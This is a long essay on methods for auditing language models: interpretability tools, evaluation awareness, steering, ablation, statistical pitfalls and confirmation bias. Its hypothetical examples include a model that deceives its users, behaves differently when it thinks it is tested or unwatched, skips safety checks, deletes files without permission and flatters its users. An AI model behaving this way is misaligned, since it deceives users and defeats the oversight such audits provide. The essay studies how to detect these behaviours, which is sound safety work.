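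They checked the account with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem and influenced the final answer more than an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. The two methods therefore agree about the arithmetic. The reported graphs add little evidence about whether the model planned to deceive, which would worry an auditor more. The conclusion that it did not rests mainly on where the NLA's output happened to mention deception.

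### Three manipulations of evaluation awareness

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should strengthen or weaken that belief in Opus 4.6 and checked whether the NLA's readings changed in the expected direction.

They first compared tests with real use, treating the 2 flags in 50 coding sessions as a noise floor of about 4%. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said that it was being tested. Only on the blackmail test did the model say so in more than 5% of transcripts. With only 50 coding sessions, however, the true flag rate in real use could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is not clearly different from real use.

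The second manipulation was steering. The researchers subtracted the model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested. Adding this direction raised the NLA's readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them. They also re-examined nine alignment evaluations from an earlier audit. Readings were already near zero on six of these and fell steadily on the other three as the steering grew stronger.

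Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it. The readings were equal or lower on all eleven, although several differences were within noise.

These results are good evidence that the NLA responds to something connected with testing. But it could still be responding to how much a text resembles a test rather than to whether the model believes it is being tested. Real use and realistic rewrites both resemble a test less than benchmarks do, and the steering direction came from a prompt that explicitly mentioned testing. The researchers' grader helps by trying to exclude explanations that only describe a text's format. A stronger check would use texts for which the two explanations predict different responses,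 such as an exam question pasted in by a real student who wants help with homework.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the readings move in the same direction as the model's belief that it is being tested. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time.

### Someone still chooses what to change

An audit that manipulates the system still depends on the auditor's expectations. A biologist can inject fluid only into a part of the cell that someone has identified. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the rhyme at the line break because earlier work had led them to look for a plan there. They also chose to record how the poem ended, so they would not have found out if the same edit had made the model more willing to lie in its next answer.

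The choice of comparison also matters, because almost any large enough disturbance will change what a network does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) addresses this in a vision model, where researchers measure a block's importance by removing it. It compares the removal with disturbances of the same size in the same place that are unrelated to what the block computed. The random direction in the reward experiment serves a similar purpose. The rhyme experiment needs such a control less, since a random push is unlikely to produce the word "mouse".

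### Backups and counterweights

A failed manipulation is harder to interpret in a network than in a simple machine, because networks often have several ways of doing the same thing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Much of the signal for the correct name comes from three attention heads, components that move information between tokens. The model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the competing one, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28.

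Eight other heads compensate when these heads are removed, so an investigator who removed only the first group would wrongly conclude that it hardly matters. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each component $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a main set $S$. They rank components by how much the effect grows:

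$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the model's output when $u$ alone is missing, $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the further change when $S$ is already missing, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. $\delta z_u$ is zero both for a backup that does nothing in the intact model and for an irrelevant component, so removing components one at a time cannot distinguish them.

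The method ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that leaves the main heads in place. But the investigator has to supply $S$. When Gong and colleagues substituted other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, which is worse than guessing. An investigator who does not already know the main pathway will probably not find its backups this way.

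Researchers also disagree about what the compensating parts are doing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they do not switch on when something else fails. They were pushing against the main component all along, and removing it leaves them with less to push against. The contribution of such a part $r$ follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

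The number $\lambda$ is 1 when the main component carries its normal signal, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when the investigator has reversed it. Suppose a part has $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. It contributes −1 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is gone. An investigator comparing only these two cases might think that a backup had switched on, although the part followed the same rule in both.

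Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal in steps in four larger models that judged whether statements were true. They fitted lines to the results at three strengths and used them to predict the results at two strengths in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at those two strengths, depending on the model. This favours a steady response over a sudden switch, though other smooth curves might fit too. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line. Whichever account is right, an auditor who suppresses one suspected pathway to deception and sees no change learns little about whether the pathway matters.

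### Right result, wrong mechanism

A successful intervention can also mislead investigators. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes much of the problem to overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Investigators can then find incompatible explanations that all pass the same causal test. Some methods yield explanations even for networks with random weights. Replacing part of an activation can also activate a pathway other than the one the investigator had in mind. The output then changes as predicted, but the model may not normally produce the behaviour that way.

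*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* points out that steering a model away from a bad behaviour may suppress the visible symptoms and leave the underlying computation unchanged. If an auditor steers against a "deception" feature and the model starts giving honest answers, the feature may be part of how the model deceives. Or the steering may have made the model more cautious in general, so that it says less of everything, including lies. The auditor could check whether the model also became less willing to answer harmless questions.

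### When two tools amount to one

Hacking's argument supports checking one tool with another only if the tools are unlikely to make the same mistake, though they may otherwise have much in common. For example, Skaer's two microscopes examined the same platelets, and Hacking accepts agreement between different light microscopes because they use unrelated properties of light.

Suppose two tools each wrongly flag 5% of harmless transcripts. If their errors are independent, both will flag 0.25% of harmless transcripts (0.05 × 0.05). But if a shared flaw makes both flag the same 4%, they will agree on a false alarm for at least 4% of harmless transcripts, and the second tool will do little to rule out the first tool's false alarms.

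Interpretability tools can share flaws in many ways. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. In the NLA paper, Claude models also wrote the summaries used to prepare the NLA, judged whether its claims were true, rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic, and judged whether the rewriting had worked. If Claude models are wrong about what a test looks like to a language model, the same mistake could enter at several of these steps, and the results would still agree.

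The attribution graphs are a more independent check on the 491 case because an SAE does not write prose and a label like "ends with 91" is easy to verify, although the graphs use the same model's activations. Agreement about "deception" would be weaker evidence if language models had written both the SAE's label and the NLA's explanation. The best check in the paper is the faulty training data behind the Russian replies, since a bad translation can be confirmed without interpreting any activations.

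The two halves of an NLA cannot verify each other in this way. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can carry enough information to rebuild an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the rebuilding half of one publicly released NLA to compare explanations. It ranked the right explanation above explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent text with a single false claim, it ranked the right one higher only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Denamganaï tested only claims that the conversation itself could settle, and claims about a model's intentions may well be harder to check.

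A tool might also agree with a human reader because both rely on the transcript. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this is the usual objection to tools that describe activations in words, since they may reproduce nearby text without using anything else in the activation. The paper reports a test on twelve models that hint at a secret word without saying it. The explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, so they were not just copying text. They might still have guessed the word from the hints, as an attentive human reader could.

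### What an intervention establishes

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies interventionism to neural networks. On this philosophical view, causal claims are best understood as claims about what would happen if someone changed part of a system. A successful, well-controlled intervention is direct evidence for such a claim. The reward experiment is evidence that something in the model's activation at one token affected whether the model gave an odd or even number on that prompt. A probe alone cannot show this, because it can detect information that the model never uses.

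An intervention can show that something has an effect, but identifying that thing takes further evidence. Hacking recalls that in 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph as the first photograph of the gene. The biologist Gunther Stent later said that the title had made no sense, because nobody then understood enough about what a gene was. Ayonrinde and Jaburi face a similar difficulty with the features inside networks. They concede that there may be no clear test of whether these features are real, and turn to the "no miracles" argument, which holds that a scientific theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. Hacking's argument about the dots supports a narrower conclusion, that something exists in the platelet at those points, whatever biologists later say about it. The narrower conclusion is safer for an auditor, since a feature can reliably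 change a model's behaviour and still have the wrong label.

It also means that an auditor can begin without a label. Skaer could investigate dense bodies before anyone knew what they were for, and an auditor can steer a model with features that nobody has named and observe the effects. This might reveal a feature connected with an unanticipated danger. But trying 100,000 features on 50 prompts at three strengths would produce 15 million responses, and someone would have to decide which of them looked strange.

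## Exploratory and confirmatory research

Among 15 million responses, some will look strange even if nothing is wrong with the model. An auditor who finds one has a reason to look further but little evidence of danger. Researchers in other fields have the same problem when they search a large dataset. Many of them therefore separate exploratory research, in which they look for patterns and hypotheses they didn't specify in advance, from confirmatory research, in which they test a hypothesis they fixed before seeing the relevant data.

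### Finding a question and testing an answer

The statistician John Tukey argued for both modes in *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory* (1980). In the abstract, reprinted on CAUSEweb, he describes exploration as an attitude rather than a bundle of techniques, and suggests that finding the question often matters more than finding the answer. He valued graphs because "the picture-examining eye is the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated" (quoted in the blog post *Tukey quote I half-remembered*). But he called it "madness" to replace either mode with the other (quoted in *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science*, 2018).

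The Dutch psychologist Adrianus de Groot had distinguished more sharply between exploratory and confirmatory research in 1956. His article, translated into English as De Groot (2014), allows researchers to run statistical tests while they explore, "just as long as one realizes that they do not have evidential impact".

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. The calculation assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. If there are no real effects, a researcher who makes 20 independent comparisons and tests only the most striking one has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting a p-value below 0.05.

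The blog post *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"* describes the mistake of using the same data twice, first to discover a hypothesis and then to test it. The hypothesis usually does well, and honest researchers can make this mistake without noticing. Wagenmakers and colleagues (2012), in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, complain that psychologists almost never commit to an analysis before they see the data. Psychologists are then tempted to adjust the analysis until it gives the result they want, and readers can hardly tell how much they adjusted it.

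The invented auditor who labelled a feature "deception" chose the label to fit the 20 most active passages, so those passages cannot also be used to test it. The colleague could test the label with a random sample, and it did badly.

Gelman (2025), in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, rejects the common contrast between exploratory graphs and confirmatory p-values, arguing that both are ways of checking a model. That seems right, and it fits Kuhn's view that anomalies depend on expectations. But de Groot's distinction still holds, because it depends on whether the researcher chose the hypothesis before or after seeing the data, and a graph can be used in either case.

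### Exploring without a theory

Tukey and de Groot were mainly concerned with existing data. The historian of science Friedrich Steinle has studied a kind of exploration that produces new data. In *Entering New Fields* (1997), he calls it exploratory experimentation and finds it mostly in periods when scientists have no theory to test, or even lack the concepts to state one.

His main example, introduced in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), dates from July 1820, when Hans Christian Ørsted discovered that an electric current affects a compass needle. Scientists across Europe repeated the experiment without trouble, but most of them could not describe what they saw, so they could not state a hypothesis to test. They were used to thinking of forces as attractions and repulsions, and the needle's behaviour did not seem to fit either. Some spent half a page describing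 the positions of a battery, a wire and a needle, and the description still covered only that one experiment.

Steinle argues that experimenters in this situation can still proceed systematically, and that a wide range of approaches lies between testing a theory and "mindless fumbling". In *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, Elliott (2007) identifies four features of this work. The experimenter varies the conditions one after another, looks for "if this, then that" rules, revises existing concepts or invents new ones when the rules do not fit, and tries to find the simplest arrangement that still produces the effect.

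An auditor could explore an unlabeled SAE feature by varying a text that activates it. Suppose the feature is active in a few customer-service transcripts with nothing obvious in common. The auditor rewrites one of them many times, changing the customer's name, the product and the tone, and the feature stays active. Then the auditor adds a line stating that a supervisor reads every conversation, and the feature becomes inactive. After more trials, the auditor finds a two-sentence prompt that still shows the effect and infers a rule that the feature is active if the text implies that nobody will check the work. The auditor didn't need to have this concept in mind at the start.

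An auditor who goes fishing searches until something passes a threshold, then reports it as if it were the only thing they had tested. An honest explorer may run the same computations, but tells readers how large the search was and presents the result as a hypothesis. The explorer then changes the conditions to see whether the pattern changes with them. A chance result will usually disappear at this step.

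People who explore the same phenomenon can arrive at different concepts. Within little more than a year of Ørsted's discovery, André-Marie Ampère in Paris had begun to explain electromagnetism by forces that act at a distance between small elements of current, and Michael Faraday in London was developing the concepts that led to his lines of force. Both men explored systematically, and each knew at least something of the other's work, but their frameworks were incompatible, and physicists were still arguing about them decades later.

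### Measuring one thing or everything

The choice between exploring and testing also depends on the instrument. *Exploratory Experiments* (Franklin, 2005) compares two studies of yeast cells, which switch some genes on and off as they prepare to divide. In the early 1980s, Lynna Hereford and collaborators studied the genes for histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. They used a Northern blot, which measures the messenger RNA from one chosen gene at a time and can take more than a day. They picked histones because they already had evidence that cells make more of them at certain stages of the cell cycle. Over two decades, biologists working this way found about 100 genes whose activity varies with the cycle.

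In 1998, Paul Spellman and colleagues used DNA microarrays, which can make 25,000 such measurements at once, to search without a particular gene in mind. From about 400,000 measurements, they identified roughly 800 genes with a cyclical pattern. Hereford's group had believed that only a small number of genes behaved this way. Spellman's group could correct that belief because microarrays did not require them to choose a gene first.

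A probe is like a Northern blot in that someone has to name the target, while an SAE is more like a microarray. Franklin points out that Spellman's group had no "local theory" about particular genes but chose what to measure using a background theory of how cells use messenger RNA. Auditors have much less background theory to rely on. Each spot on a microarray corresponds to a known gene, but nobody knows in advance what an SAE feature represents, or whether the SAE has a feature for the thing that matters.

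Elliott's own example is closer to a safety audit, because the researchers know they are looking for harm but not what causes it. In 2005 a working group led by the toxicologist Gunter Oberdörster proposed a plan for screening nanoparticles. It called for tests on many tissues and measurements of about fifteen properties, including size, shape, surface charge and storage time. Toxicologists had traditionally found that harm grows with the mass of a substance. But a smaller mass of nanoparticles can do as much harm or more if its surface area is larger, and researchers who varied only the mass would have missed that effect.

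Elliott considers such work exploratory even though everyone involved is looking for toxic effects, because the researchers do not yet know which conditions produce them. An audit is exploratory in the same way when the auditor looks for harmful behaviour without assuming what triggers it.

### Eight hundred false hits

Measuring everything tends to produce many false positives. Suppose an auditor wants to know how a new model differs from its predecessor. They run both models on the same prompts and use an SAE with 16,384 features, which works on both models, to compare each feature's average activity in the two sets of transcripts. If no feature truly differs, each comparison still has a 5% chance of a false positive at a 5% threshold, so the auditor should expect about 819 false positives (16,384 × 0.05).

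If one feature in a hundred has a label related to deception, about eight of these false hits will seem to concern deception. An auditor worried about deception could write a persuasive report about those eight. Features also respond to overlapping inputs, so false hits tend to occur in groups. This makes the number of false hits less predictable, though it doesn't change the expected number. A group of related hits can also look like several independent pieces of evidence.

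The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons:

$$\frac{0.05}{16{,}384} \approx 0.000003$$

With this threshold, the chance of even one false hit among all 16,384 features is at most 5%. But the correction also removes real differences. A feature whose true difference is three standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation) passes the uncorrected 5% threshold of 1.96 standard errors about 85% of the time. It passes the corrected threshold of 4.67 standard errors only about 5% of the time, which makes the correction a bad choice for an auditor who is trying to catch a danger.

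The alternative is to explore with the lenient threshold and then confirm on fresh transcripts. Testing all 819 features again at 5% would still leave about 41 false hits, so the auditor has to correct for the number of candidates. If the second set of transcripts is as large as the first, the real feature passes about 16% of the time with 819 candidates (a threshold of about 0.00006) and about 58% of the time with ten (a threshold of 0.005).

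A short list helps a lot, but only if the real feature is on it. Getting down to ten features means discarding 809, and an auditor who chooses by reading the labels will probably keep the ones that match their idea of a danger. Choosing the ten largest differences avoids this bias, but a modest real difference can easily rank below ten differences that arose by chance.

The auditor also needs to generate the fresh transcripts from new prompts. If the first set of prompts happened to include 30 questions about poker, new responses to the same prompts will reproduce any pattern that depends on poker. Even a difference confirmed on new prompts may be harmless, since any two models will differ in many ways that don't matter.

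### Whether it matters when someone thought of the hypothesis

An old objection to treating predictions specially is that the transcripts are the same whether an auditor thought of the hypothesis before or after reading them, so they should support it equally in either case.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether evidence confirms a theory less strongly if people already knew the evidence when they proposed the theory. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Patrick Maher calls the view that it does the "predictivist thesis" and counts Leibniz, Peirce, Popper and Kuhn among its supporters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* quotes two opponents. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes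 argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, and that the extra support comes from this reason.

A calculation shows how far Keynes was right. Suppose two auditors, Anna and Ben, report the same feature, and in both cases the data are 100 times more probable if the feature differs between the models than if it does not. Anna named the feature in advance because earlier experiments suggested a 10% chance that it differed. Her odds go from 1:9 to 100:9, or a probability of about 92%. Ben picked it because it had the strongest result of all 16,384 features. If exactly one feature differs and he had no reason to favour any of them, his odds go from 1:16,383 to 100:16,383, or a probability of about 0.6%.

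The data multiply both auditors' odds by the same factor, as the objection requires. Their final probabilities are far apart because Anna had evidence from earlier experiments, while Ben had only his search. If Anna's starting 10% had come from a general fear of deceptive models instead, her 92% would be no better justified than that fear.

When someone formed a hypothesis matters only as a clue to how they arrived at it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, notes that many philosophers have moved from asking when a hypothesis appeared to asking whether someone designed it to fit the data. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that designing a theory to fit the data is a defective method only when it does not guard against overfitting, which means fitting the accidental details of a particular dataset along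 with its real pattern. For example, a label like "deception, except in card games, and also surprise parties" may fit 20 passages perfectly and fail on the next 20.

In principle, Ben could correct for his search without new data, because he knows he compared 16,384 features. An auditor who has read transcripts for a week cannot say how many ideas they considered and dropped, so they cannot make the same correction. They can test an idea on fresh transcripts instead, because that test is valid however many ideas they dropped.

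Dellsén argues that others have less reason to suspect a researcher of manipulating or inventing data when the hypothesis was built to fit the data than when the hypothesis came first. Fraud is probably rare in audits, but an auditor who has announced a prediction has a motive to read an ambiguous transcript in its favour.

### The dead salmon and the untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotions the people felt. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity was significantly related to the task, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of comparisons.

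*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to BERT, an early language model. The researchers replaced BERT's learned weights with random ones, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and averaged its activations over each sentence. They then found the main directions in which these averages varied at each layer. Some of these directions correlated (p < 0.05) with whether the sentence was positive or negative. A simple probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than one would expect from a network that has learned nothing.

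The researchers deliberately left out the correction, which they expect would remove the correlations. The probe, by contrast, succeeds because random layers scramble the information about which words are in a sentence without destroying all of it. The probe can therefore learn that certain patterns go with words like "awful", and an investigator might credit the network with what the probe learned.

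The paper distinguishes four ways for a finding to go wrong. The first is estimation error, where the result depends on chance, for example because the investigator used too little data or did not correct for multiple comparisons. The second is misspecification, where no explanation of the permitted form fits well, as when an auditor looks for one "deception" feature but the behaviour depends on hundreds of features together. The third is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when a probe detects sentiment and the investigator concludes that the network computes it. The fourth is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The BERT demonstration combines estimation error with a mismatch.

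Comparison with randomised networks helps with the mismatch. The investigator runs the same analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies, then counts how many copies score at least as well:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even this small number can be enough for a 5% threshold.

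The researchers tried this with 100 randomised copies and 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing, but they did not differ significantly from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its later layers did show an upward trend. When the probes tested for parts of speech instead, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies.

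They also asked whether Pythia-160m, another small language model, represents where places are. This time they randomised the later layers but kept the embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that the model first uses to represent each token. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. This comparison therefore measures only what the trained layers add to the embeddings.

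An auditor comparing two chatbots could shuffle which model each transcript came from and count the hits again, to see how many hits chance produces with these features. This would be a better baseline than a random network, which would be too easy to beat. The auditor could also compare two versions of the old model that differ only in the random starting point of their training. Features that differ just as much between those two versions probably do not reflect anything special about the new model.

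### When several explanations fit

None of this solves non-identifiability. The paper gives the example of a network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. An investigator who switches off $B$ finds that the output still equals $X$ and concludes that $A$ explains it. Another switches off $A$ and concludes that $B$ does. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

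More data of the same kind will not help either, because $A$ and $B$ agree on every possible input. The investigators have to change one without changing the other. If they set $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that mentions only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 refutes the other explanation in the same way. Only an explanation that includes both parts correctly predicts the results of both interventions.

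In an audit, $A$ might represent "this is a test" and $B$ "this request is harmful", with the model refusing if either is active. If every harmful request in the transcripts comes from a safety test, an auditor who worries about evaluation awareness can report that the model refuses because it recognises tests, while a more trusting colleague can report that it refuses because it recognises harm. Even thousands more transcripts from the same tests would fit both explanations. A harmful request that does not look like a test would begin to separate them, but an auditor has to think of trying one.

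Bayes' rule shows what happens in the meantime. For two explanations $E_1$ and $E_2$ and transcripts $T$:

$$\frac{P(E_1 \mid T)}{P(E_2 \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid E_1)}{P(T \mid E_2)} \times \frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_2)}$$

If both explanations fit equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, however many transcripts there are. An auditor who began 80% confident in the sinister explanation ends 80% confident, and one who began at 20% stays at 20%. Each may feel they have learned a great deal because their favoured explanation passed every test, but their confidence still depends entirely on what they expected at the start.

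*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research groups that explained how the same model performed a mathematical task. Both explanations appeared valid, but the mechanisms they described contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that without agreed criteria for comparing explanations, researchers will either suspend judgement or fall back on subjective preferences. They propose a set of explanatory virtues, including simplicity and "fruitfulness", which is how well an explanation predicts data that wasn't available when it was proposed. They also favour explanations that are hard to vary, so that researchers can't easily adjust them to fit a contrary result.

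Fruitfulness is a good reason to prefer fresh data only when explanations make different predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which many incompatible explanations remained even after researchers selected for both accuracy and minimal size. When the remaining explanations make the same predictions, an honest report includes all of them. For the refusals, the auditor would write that recognising a test and recognising harm would each be enough to explain them.

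### An audit in two stages

A sensible auditor would explore first and confirm afterwards. While exploring, they can use any tool, follow hunches and change direction, as long as they record what they tried. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands because such work is meant to produce hypotheses.

Suppose comparing the two chatbots produces 1,100 hits at the 5% threshold. Chance alone would produce about 819, so perhaps 280 are real, but the auditor cannot tell which. They choose ten to study more closely, vary the prompts, and find that one feature is active when the text implies that nobody will check the work. It appears to be more active in the new model.

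At this point the auditor may claim to have found a candidate. The report should give the number of features compared, the number of hits expected by chance and the reason for choosing these ten. It should not give the feature's p-value as evidence. The exception is a discovery that points to something anyone can check directly, like the bad translations behind Claude's Russian replies.

Before the second stage, the auditor writes down the feature, the prediction, the threshold of 0.005 for ten candidates, and the result that would count against the hypothesis. Researchers call this preregistration when they deposit the plan publicly. A colleague who has not seen the earlier prompts then writes new ones. The new prompts should also distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. For example, if the feature might simply respond to informal writing, the colleague needs formal prompts that don't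 mention checking and informal prompts that mention a supervisor.

If the prediction succeeds, the auditor can claim that the feature is more active in the new model on prompts of this kind, but not yet that the new model behaves worse when nobody is watching. To test the second claim, they would need to choose a behaviour in advance, such as skipping a safety check in a coding task, and see whether steering with the feature changes that behaviour more than steering with a random direction does.

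If the prediction fails, the auditor may report that the test did not support the hypothesis, along with the chance that the prediction would have succeeded if the hypothesis were true. That chance was 58% in the earlier calculation, so the test would miss a real difference of the size assumed there about 42% of the time.

The auditor may also notice something new during the second stage, such as the new model flattering its users. That observation is exploratory, however striking, and needs to be tested on fresh transcripts. The second stage also provides no evidence about the 1,090 hits that were set aside, which could easily include a danger that did not fit the auditor's idea of one.

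## Confirmation bias in human and AI auditors

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. An auditor who sets aside 1,090 hits may be protecting an existing belief or may be short of time, and the two look the same to an observer. The bias can damage an audit in several ways, and correcting for one may not correct for the others.

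Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot flatters its users. If they only send it bad poems and ask for its opinion, their search is biased, because they will not learn how the model behaves when users aren't seeking praise. If they count "What an interesting question" as flattery because they expected flattery, their interpretation is biased. If they miss the model deleting a file without permission while they are counting compliments in the same transcript, the problem is inattention. More varied prompts would improve the search, but they would not help an auditor who reads every polite reply as flattery. Inattention does not require a belief, since the auditor could miss the deleted file without having any opinion about whether the model flatters users.

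### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In the classic experiment on biased search, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each. After each set, Wason told them whether it followed the rule. They were to announce their answer only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

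A student who suspects that the numbers go up by two might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Every set that goes up by two follows the real rule, so the student could test such sets forever without discovering the mistake. The set 1, 2, 50 would expose it, because the student expects a "no" and hears a "yes". Hearing a "no" is not always enough to expose it. The set 6, 4, 2 breaks both the real rule and the student's, so the student would already expect a "no".

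Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced any. Wason calculated the ratio of sets that were incompatible with the students' stated reasons to sets that were compatible. It averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 had not tried a single incompatible set. The 22 also stopped sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets, compared with 8 for the six.

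The students did not always change their approach after Wason rejected a rule. More than half the time, their next set still fitted the rejected rule, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* compares the first triple to the observation that starts a scientific inquiry, and each new triple to an experiment. In an audit, the first triple might correspond to a strange transcript, and the new triples to the auditor's prompts. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which repeats the task with language models, reports that 21 of Wason's 29 students eventually found the rule. The students had the advantage of an experimenter who told them when a rule they announced was wrong, whereas an auditor who announces a wrong conclusion about a new model may never hear about it.

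### When it makes sense to test what you expect

Wason designed the task so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly mislead. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is better understood as a "positive test strategy", in which people tend to test the cases where they expect to find what they are looking for. People who do this aren't necessarily protecting a belief, and their tests can still prove them wrong.

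How likely a test is to expose a wrong hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis overlaps with the truth. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts and believes that the model deceives its users in exactly the 100 where a certain feature is active. The model does deceive users in 100 transcripts, but the feature is active in only 60 of them. If the auditor reads a random transcript with the feature active, there is a 40% chance that the model is honest in it, which would disprove the hypothesis. If they read a random one without the feature, the chance of finding a deception the hypothesis didn't predict is 40 in 9,900, or about 0.4%.

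In general, let $N$ be the number of transcripts, $h$ the number in which the hypothesis predicts deception, $t$ the number that contain deception, and $o$ the number that belong to both groups. The chance that one transcript refutes the hypothesis is

$$\frac{h-o}{h} \text{ for a positive test, and } \frac{t-o}{N-h} \text{ for a negative test.}$$

The positive test is about a hundred times better in this example because deception is rare. Nearly all the transcripts without the feature are honest, as the auditor predicted, so reading them seldom reveals any deception. Dangerous behaviour is presumably rare in most models, so the popular advice to look for evidence where one does not expect to find it can be wrong for an auditor.

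The strategy fails when $o = h$, meaning the hypothesis is true wherever it applies but too narrow. The first expression is then zero, so no number of positive tests will reveal the mistake. The students were in this situation because every set that goes up by two is also an increasing set. An auditor would be too if they suspected a model of lying about its developer's finances when it actually lies about anything users cannot check. Every question about the finances would produce another lie and make the auditor more confident. The developer would then train the model to be honest about money without discovering that the problem is broader.

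This may happen often in audits that begin with one specific worry, because the worry can easily be narrower than the tendency behind it. Only tests outside the hypothesis can reveal the mismatch, and such tests rarely find anything. In the example with 10,000 transcripts, the auditor would need to read about 170 transcripts without the feature for an even chance of finding a deception they had not predicted.

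### The gorilla in the data

In a famous psychology film, students pass basketballs while a person in a gorilla suit walks into the middle, pounds their chest and leaves. About half of the viewers who are told to count one team's passes miss the gorilla. Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, asked whether having a hypothesis could likewise make people miss things in their data.

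They made up a dataset that supposedly contained the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day, with men and women in separate files. One group of students had to consider three hypotheses: that men and women differed in their average steps, that steps and body mass index were negatively correlated in women, and that they were positively correlated in men. These students also had to say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was asked only what it concluded from the data. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a gorilla waving.

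*Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a post by the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, reports that 14 of the 19 students with a hypothesis missed the gorilla (74%), compared with 5 of the 14 without one (36%). Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to discover it, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Since 64% of the students without a hypothesis found the gorilla and 26% of those with one did, the first group was about 2.4 times as likely to find it.

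They report P = 0.034 from Fisher's exact test. This test asks how often such an uneven split would occur if the instructions made no difference, so that the same 14 students would have found the gorilla in either group. The probability that exactly $k$ of those 14 end up in the group without hypotheses is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{14}{k}\binom{19}{14-k}}{\binom{33}{14}}$$

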